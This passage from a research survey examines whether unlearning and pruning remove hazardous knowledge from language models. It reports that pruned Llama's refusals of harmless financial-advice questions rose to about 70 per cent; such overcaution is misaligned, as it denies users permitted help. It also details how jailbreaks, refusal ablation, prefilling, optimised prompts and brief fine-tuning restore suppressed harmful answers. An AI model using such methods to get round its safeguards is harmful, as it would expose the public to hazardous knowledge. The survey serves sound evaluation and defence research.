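| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
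| Many-shot, 256 dialogues | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Many-shot prompting remained effective on Llama after pruning. With 16 sample dialogues, the pruned model scored 0.245, slightly higher than the original's 0.218. The sample answers may partly make up for what pruning removed, but the pruned Qwen models showed no such recovery. The strongest attack combined refusal ablation with prefilling. After pruning, it still scored 0.35 on Llama (down from 0.67), 0.13 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.46 on the larger one. The pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text under this attack, which suggests that pruning reduced more than their tendency to comply.

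#### One set of weights for many harms

Orgad and colleagues repeated the search with requests from a single category of harm, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, after removing any request that belonged to both. The pruned model gave fewer harmful answers for almost every pair of categories. The weights found for different harms also overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for trivia questions. This agrees with the spread that Zhang and colleagues found with a quite different method.

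Control experiments suggest that the effect depends on which weights are removed. Removing the same number of weights at random, matched for size and location, changed nothing. Removing the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones reduced harm less. When the researchers tried to prune factual recall, trivia accuracy and harmful answers declined together, so the method doesn't separate every ability as cleanly.

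Alignment training seems to create the separation between harmful answers and general ability. Pruning cut the harm score under prefilling by 92 per cent in the aligned Llama and 48 per cent in its base model, while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than five points. The developers of OLMo-3-7B published checkpoints from each stage of training, so the researchers could compare the stages. After the model had learned from example dialogues, pruning reduced harmful answers by only 39 per cent once refusals were ablated, with a loss of up to ten points of accuracy. After preference training, pruning reduced them by 94 per cent. Later stages add many kinds of training, so confirming that alignment is responsible would require a controlled experiment. Model size also mattered, as the researchers could not separate harmful answers from general ability in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

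Pruning had a side effect much like that of unlearning. On harmless questions about financial advice, a field where models learn to refuse some requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3 to 70.1 per cent. The Qwen models rarely refused, but the smaller one started apologising before it answered, in 73.0 per cent of its replies.

#### Recognising harm without producing it

After pruning, the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the danger, but the researchers had to get past their refusals first. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B refused 99 per cent of requests to explain why something was harmful, compared with 1 per cent before. When the researchers wrote the start of its answers, its explanations scored 3.9 out of 5, down from 5.0. Llama's score fell only from 4.6 to 4.2. Llama still recognised every harmful request, but it called 32 per cent of harmless ones harmful,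 up from 2 per cent, so it had become worse at telling the two apart.

Refusal and harmful answers also depend on different parts of the models. The researchers could remove refusals by pruning within five to seven consecutive layers, or 11 to 16 per cent of each model. Pruning within so few consecutive layers never disabled harmful answers, and in the Qwen models even half the layers were not enough.

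Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of the behaviour. Thirty examples can't teach a model how to answer requests about malware, privacy and physical harm, so much of the necessary knowledge must have survived. The recovery was only partial, though. When another model rated how useful each answer would be to a wrongdoer, the unpruned models' median score was 9 out of 10, and more of the pruned models' answers scored 4 or less. Some of these low-scoring answers had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but nothing a person could act on. StrongREJECT gave several such answers high scores, so it can overstate how much a model has recovered. Pruning may have destroyed the knowledge these answers lacked, or more examples might have brought it back.

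#### A separate kind of misbehaviour

Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, the broad hostility that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. Pruning the weights identified from one set before fine-tuning made the broad misbehaviour rarer, usually even when the fine-tuning used another set. The model still learned to give the bad advice. Pruning for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by less. A forget set of harmful questions and answers therefore probably gives little protection against emergent misalignment.

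### Lost knowledge or lost ability to answer

If the tart town's model no longer writes recipes after unlearning, it may have lost the facts about baking tarts, or it may still have them but be unable to turn them into a recipe.

Several results show that unlearning does more than add a refusal to the start of each answer. After Safe Unlearning, even prefilling elicited no harmful answers from Llama. The training also made specific harmful content less likely. In one harmful answer to an unseen question, the probability of a key word fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004. These results don't show that the model lost the underlying facts, because a model that kept them but could no longer continue any harmful procedure would behave the same way.

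The spread of unlearning to unseen questions is easier to explain as a lost ability to answer than as lost knowledge. A hundred answers contain few of the facts needed for a hundred different questions. For the model to lose those other facts, forgetting would have to spread from one set of facts to another, and Kim and colleagues saw no special effect of that kind even between facts about the same invented author. But a model could lose a shared ability to write harmful answers all at once. The pruning results suggest that such an ability exists and that a model can lose it while keeping much of its knowledge.

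WMDP scores are the best evidence that a model has lost knowledge. RMU brings them close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the test gives a model no way to refuse. But if Dang and colleagues are right that RMU works by scrambling the activations that hazardous text produces, the later layers may still hold facts that the model can't retrieve. A score near chance therefore shows only that the knowledge isn't available under ordinary questioning.

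The pruning results don't settle the question for unlearning either, because pruning changed only a few tens of thousands of weights in Llama, whereas Safe Unlearning trained all of them and could have removed more from the model. Zhang and colleagues measured compliance, perplexity and general ability, but didn't test for hazardous facts in a form that the model can't refuse. Giving their unlearned models the WMDP questions would help to distinguish the two explanations, as would recovery attacks.

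What the model has lost matters most when a developer publishes the weights. Users who can only send text to the model may be unable to restore its ability to answer, though many-shot prompting nearly did so with the pruned Llama. Anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to restore that ability with only a few dozen examples, as Orgad and colleagues did, unless the model has lost the knowledge too.

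## Testing an unlearned model by trying to elicit the knowledge again

An unlearned model that scores near chance on hazardous questions may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold the knowledge in its weights but be unable to use it when asked directly. In the second case, unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge.

Suppose two models each get 25 per cent on four-choice questions about plum tarts, which is no better than guessing. One never read a tart recipe, while the other read thousands but now has its activations scrambled by unlearning whenever a question mentions plums. A tester can't tell them apart with plain questions and has to change the conditions, for example by wording the question so that the scrambling doesn't start, or by training the model briefly so that it stops. If correct answers return, the model still had the knowledge, provided the tester didn't supply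 it. If they don't, the model may still have knowledge that this attempt failed to recover.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the town held its last tart fair in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the model's weights after learning it, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

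*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, nothing in the unlearned weights would help anyone work out which year the model had originally learned. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so researchers attack the model instead. A successful attack shows that the value is above zero, but no number of failed attacks can show that it is zero.

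According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an unlearned model should ideally remain unable to show the unwanted behaviour under knowledge-extraction attacks, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning.

### WMDP++

In August 2026 Diamant and colleagues published WMDP++, which supplements the WMDP questions with attempts to extract the unlearned knowledge, including three jailbreaks. It also adds 100 harmless "boundary" questions in each field, on topics that border the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2 wrote the boundary questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only language models checked the biology set.

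The table shows the biology results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. ELM trains a model to avoid the words it associates with expertise in the topic. SimNPO is negative preference optimisation (NPO) without the frozen copy of the original model. OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning step that would affect the retain set.

| Method | Plain hazardous questions | Under the strongest jailbreak | MMLU (general) | Boundary questions |
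|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | Not reported | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |

RMU and SimNPO look equally successful when tested with plain questions. The strongest jailbreak barely raises the RMU model's score, but it brings the SimNPO model's score most of the way back to the original.

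The RMU model resisted elicitation, but its MMLU score had fallen by 20 points and it did no better than guessing on the boundary questions. A model that can hardly answer any biology question will also do badly under a jailbreak, so general damage may explain some of the resistance. It can't explain all of it, because SimNPO lost slightly more on MMLU and almost as much on the boundary questions, yet its hazardous knowledge came back.

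Some of the apparent damage to harmless knowledge may also be suppression. When Diamant and colleagues put solved boundary questions in the prompt before new ones, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B raised its biology score from 28 to 93 per cent. Solved school and college biology questions also raised its score on the hazardous questions from 26.6 to 55.8 per cent, so the hazardous knowledge had survived along with the harmless knowledge.

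For the other methods, solved examples usually left scores near chance or lowered them. Many of the Llama scores were exactly 24.67 or 24.74 per cent, which is 314 or 315 correct answers out of 1,273, and several boundary scores were exactly 25 out of 100. The most likely reason for the same counts recurring across methods is that the models chose the same letter for every question. The two jailbreaks that need only query access gave the same figures for SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama, and they pushed NPO and ELM below their scores on plain questions. An attack that stops a model from choosing between options can't show whether the model knows the answer. The paper doesn't report the original model's scores under these jailbreaks, which would have shown whether a model with the knowledge can still answer under them.

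Diamant and colleagues have good evidence that SimNPO and OrthoGrad only suppress knowledge, because an optimised prompt recovered it. Their suggestion that models are relatively safe from attackers without access to the weights has weaker support.

They also tried PAIR, in which one model rewrites the prompt for another, but dropped it because the attacking model gave away answers. Sometimes it stated the correct answer outright, which they could catch by checking whether the target was only repeating an answer from the prompt. It also gave indirect clues, which were harder to catch. For example, if the question is why a baker pricks pastry before baking it, the prompt might open with a remark about bakers who struggle with trapped air. A model never trained on text about pastry could then choose the right option, and the tester would record this as recovered knowledge.

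### Recovery with prompts alone

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods by making simple changes to the wording of WMDP biology questions. One change raised the score of Zephyr-7B unlearned with ELM from about 30 to 57.3 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent before unlearning. None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery. Three of them, including RMU and circuit breakers, preserved the model's general ability. The other four, including TAR, which trains a model to resist later tampering, reduced it. Jang and colleagues suggest that this reduction may partly explain why those four resisted the rewording. The same difficulty arises with RMU on Llama in WMDP++.

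They also found that the form of the answer affects the score. The RMU model gave a usable letter only about 40 per cent of the time, and about 40 per cent of those letters were right. Counting every other reply as a random guess among the four options gives 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 = 31 per cent, close to the overall result. A tester who looked only at the overall figure would miss that the model did clearly better than chance when it gave a usable letter, though the questions it answered may have been easier. Reading the probabilities of the four letters directly gave much the same overall accuracy, so the unusable replies weren't just concealing correct choices.

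Earlier attacks by other researchers, which changed the model's weights, show that RMU removes knowledge less robustly than Jang and colleagues concluded. Jang and colleagues had tested RMU with reworded prompts and with probes on the activations, and neither recovered much.

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *REBEL*, where they use one language model to improve prompts over several rounds. On 100 WMDP biology questions, the attack succeeded 93 per cent of the time against a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained to say it didn't know, up from 32 per cent with the plain questions. Against SimNPO, success rose only from 22 to 33 per cent. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time against SimNPO, up from 2 per cent, and 22 per cent of the time against a model that had revealed nothing when asked plainly.

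These figures count a question as leaked if any one of up to 4,220 prompts succeeds, so they don't measure accuracy. The model that writes the prompts is given the correct answer, and on WMDP it is also given the target's probabilities for the four options. If each prompt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding by luck, 98.5 per cent of questions would count as leaked. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers only about 70 per cent of the full biology set correctly. Unless the 100 questions were unusually easy, some of the 93 successes must be on questions that the original model got wrong.

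Running the same search against a model that never had the knowledge would show whether the search recovers knowledge or steers the model to the answer. TOFU makes this easy because its authors are invented, so ordinary models know nothing about them. Without that comparison, the REBEL results show that the unlearned models can be made to give the right answers, but not how much of each answer came from the model rather than the search.

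### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

A researcher with the weights can avoid the problem of clues by training the model on text that doesn't contain the answers. Łucki, Wei and colleagues did this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), with versions of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU and NPO. For comparison, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a version to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. They count unlearning as failed if any method recovers substantial accuracy without changing the weights or by training on data with little connection to the target knowledge.

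The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4 per cent.

| Attempt at recovery | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimised prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing a direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
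| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Ten passages from the retain set restored 92 per cent of the accuracy that RMU had removed, 66 per cent for NPO and 80 per cent for refusal training, while general ability fell by less than two points. The retain set contains no hazardous material by design, and ten passages are too few to teach a model the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions. With 1,000 such passages, all three models recovered fully.

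Removing a direction from the activations, which works much like refusal ablation, completely undid RMU without any training. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides knowledge in much the same way as safety training does. NPO was the most resistant overall, and they see signs of deeper unlearning in it. However, it lowered the MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent, whereas RMU lowered it by only one point.

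Results with optimised prompts also depend on who runs the test. Earlier studies reported that GCG, the gradient-guided search, failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU and reached 53.9 per cent. Diamant and colleagues later used the same code on the same published RMU model and reached 36.4 per cent. A single group's strongest attack is therefore a poor estimate of the strongest attack possible.

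High multiple-choice accuracy doesn't mean a user could get useful help. Some of the prompts that restored the RMU model's scores also let it hold a conversation again, but its answers to the WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident. Other prompts recovered most of the accuracy, but the model still couldn't converse properly.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Many relearning tests fine-tune the model on part of the forget set and measure how quickly its accuracy returns. Deeb and Roger point out that this measure has no reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, the knowledge may have remained in the model, or 50 steps may be enough to teach it from scratch. Defences that only slow fine-tuning would also do well on this test.

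One test uses facts that don't help anyone guess one another. For example, knowing when a tart fair took place doesn't help a model work out when an unrelated bakery opened. Researchers make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining can't teach the test facts, so any that the model recovers must already have been in its weights. Retraining could still reveal them by undoing a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind.

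They applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B with 157 questions in each fifth, using dates of historical events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They unlearned the facts from plain prose but tested with multiple-choice questions, so a model that had learned to avoid only one format would not pass. Their measure was

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

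For three methods (RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain set, and training on wrong answers), the recovery rate for knowledge from the original training was at least 88 per cent. This rate overstates recovery somewhat because it includes correct guesses, but most of the knowledge was clearly still there. For example, if the original model scored 75 per cent and the unlearned one 66, the recovery rate would be 88 per cent. Subtracting the 25 per cent expected from guessing from both scores would lower it to 41 out of 50, or 82 per cent. With the same original score, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 33 per cent from guessing.

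Even when Deeb and Roger unlearned so strongly that performance on the retain set collapsed, retraining often brought the facts back. The need to preserve the model's other abilities therefore does not explain why unlearning failed to remove the facts.

They also tested whether retraining could raise accuracy by itself. They invented names and birth years that the model had never seen, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, and some of that gain probably came from reporting the best result over many training runs. This never-trained control shows that retraining on the other facts could account for only a small part of the recovery.

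The result was different when the researchers first taught a model the same invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. RMU still left most of them recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. If the model scored close to 100 per cent before unlearning, the never-trained control would have a recovery rate of about 31 per cent, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are less deeply embedded and easier to erase. TOFU relies on such facts, whereas hazardous knowledge usually comes from the original training, so a method that passes TOFU may still fail to remove hazardous knowledge.

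This test would miss hidden knowledge if unlearning hid every fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried one hard case, training a model to withhold certain people's birthdays while still giving others'. Unlearning cut its accuracy on the withheld birthdays to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent. They also note that the method can't easily test skills, because a skill can't be divided into independent pieces like a list of dates. Someone who practises baking cherry tarts, for example, will also get better at baking plum tarts.

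### Eleven attacks on the same unlearned models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompt attacks with tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions from each, and tested them with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The table shows the best version from six of the methods. MT-Bench scores are out of ten, and the other figures are percentages. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and RepNoise pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards noise.

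| Method | Plain biology questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

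Circuit breakers look almost perfect when tested with prompts alone. The best of five prompt attacks gained two points, while tampering with the model gained 40. Fine-tuning was especially effective and undid the leading methods within 16 training steps.

TAR resisted tampering best, but it left the model barely able to write fluent text. GradDiff damaged fluency just as badly and still lost nearly all its protection, so damaging a model's fluency doesn't necessarily make it resistant. RMU did best among the methods that kept a model usable. It lowered MMLU by only five points here, so the 20-point loss in WMDP++ probably reflects how Diamant and colleagues tuned RMU as well as the method itself.

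Some of the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers from the forget set, which might teach the model something new. A model can't learn much in sixteen steps, and tampering raised the original model's score by only one point. But the original model already knew most of what it could learn from the papers, so its small gain doesn't show how much a model without the knowledge would learn. This comparison lacks the never-trained control that Deeb and Roger used.

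### How long resistance lasts

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) says in its introduction that current unlearning methods are fragile and that harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally undo the unlearning. Several newer methods therefore aim to make unlearning survive further training.

TAR uses costly training against simulated attacks. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), adding sharpness-aware minimisation to NPO gives comparable resistance for far less computing. Ordinary unlearning looks for weights θ with a low loss. Sharpness-aware unlearning looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the worst small shift δ:

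minimise over θ: the largest value of loss(θ + δ) for any small δ

This method makes small weight changes, like those early in fine-tuning, less likely to bring the knowledge back. It protects only against changes up to a chosen size, so longer training could still restore it. Matching TAR is also only partly reassuring, since TAR's developers found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, as Deeb and Roger note.

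*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) measures how an unlearned model's resistance declines with relearning. It reports one minus accuracy on WMDP biology, which is converted to accuracy here. After NPO, Zephyr-7B answered 26 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly. Three passes of relearning raised this to 51 per cent, and relearning on 60 samples from the forget set raised it to 63 per cent, about the same as before unlearning. With an added procedure called BECON, accuracy after 60 samples was only 36 per cent. This is a large improvement, but 60 samples is a small number for an attacker, and we can't tell from this result what several hundred would do.

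The choice of relearning data matters as much as the amount. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tests relearning on TOFU with data from the forget set, the retain set or both, and finds that using both recovers the most forgotten content for every unlearning method. Some models look robust when the attacker has only retain data, but return most of the forgotten content once forget data is added. The FRP method allowed the least recovery under the combined attack in every test. But models learn TOFU's facts during fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to knowledge from a model's original training.

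A developer can also keep hazardous text out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Its advantage over unlearning is that a brief round of fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge the model never learned, so an attacker has to supply it. The filter has to be thorough, since OpenAI removed only part of gpt-oss's biology data and this made no substantial difference. Filtering also can't help a model that has already been trained.

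TAR and the RMU version trained by Diamant and colleagues are the most resistant in these comparisons, but both models lost much of their general ability, and neither result shows that the knowledge was removed. BECON and sharpness-aware training have delayed recovery without such clear damage to general ability, but at attack budgets that a determined attacker could exceed.

### What a sound test needs

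Testing works better with several kinds of elicitation, because defenses that resist one kind often fail against another. ELM resisted most but not all rewordings, RMU resisted ordinary prompts but not fine-tuning on ten passages of general biology, and circuit breakers resisted five prompt attacks but not fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) collects fine-tuning and other tampering attacks in one toolkit and measures a model's harmfulness and general ability after an attack.

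The retraining data must not contain the answers to the test questions, so the test must use held-out facts that are independent of the facts used for retraining. Using different questions is not enough, because two questions about plum tarts may look different and still depend on the same oven temperature.

The tester also needs a model that never had the knowledge, and should give it exactly the same treatment. Suppose the tart town's developer has 500 independent facts and retrains three models on 400 of them. On the other 100, the original model then scores 75 per cent, the unlearned one 66, and a model that never saw a tart recipe 30. A fair estimate of what survived is

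surviving share = (unlearned − never trained) ÷ (original − never trained)

which is 36 ÷ 45, or 80 per cent. If the never-trained model had scored 60, the share would be only 40 per cent, because retraining would have taught most of what the unlearned model seemed to remember. A model trained on filtered data would make a good control for real hazardous knowledge, as long as it had the same size and general ability. Invented facts are easier to obtain, but they test only how much the retraining itself can teach.

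All three models need the same training budget, including the number of settings the tester tries. Deeb and Roger restored a RepNoise model to the accuracy of the fine-tuned original, but only after an unusually wide search. If they had searched less, RepNoise would have appeared to remove the knowledge. Searching more widely for the unlearned model than for the control could make removed knowledge appear to remain, because the best result of many runs is partly luck.

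Accuracy and compliance need separate measurements. Multiple-choice scores can recover while the model's written answers remain useless, and a model can start complying again without saying anything correct, as in some of the pruned models' answers after fine-tuning. Pairing WMDP questions with a check on written answers would measure both.

The test should also include elicitation methods that were not used to build the forget set. If a prompt failed to elicit certain harmful answers for the forget set, it will probably fail to elicit them in the test too, even if the model can still give them. Che and colleagues similarly kept their prompt attacks out of the unlearning process so that the attacks could stand in for ones nobody has invented yet.

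Even with these precautions, a tester may fail to find knowledge the model still has. Experiments with password-locked models showed that training recovers little when correct behaviour is too rare to reward, and the same could be true of an unlearned model.

### When attackers cannot reach the weights

Many of the strongest results come from changing the weights, and a company that serves its model over the internet may object that its users can't do this. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU was designed for attackers who can only query the model, and that their own tests go beyond this threat model (the abilities a defender assumes an attacker has). If the company also offers fine-tuning, it can apply unlearning again after each customer's training. Deeb and Roger also accept that safety doesn't always require removing the knowledge. If nobody can get the harmful knowledge out through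 the service, the public is protected even if that knowledge is still in the weights.

This is a fair defence of suppression, but it depends on the weights staying private and on prompts failing to elicit the knowledge. The developer can test only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so an attacker may still extract the knowledge even if every test prompt fails. The ELM results show that a small change of wording can elicit it from a model that had seemed secure.

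Che and colleagues found that models vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best of those prompts. A developer could therefore use what a brief fine-tuning attack recovers as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover. Rybak and colleagues, however, report that how a model relearns only weakly predicts how much their evolved prompts can extract. The two studies may be measuring different things, because Rybak's prompt writer sees the answers and can put clues in the prompts. If those clues account for much of REBEL's success, there would be little reason to expect relearning speed to predict it.
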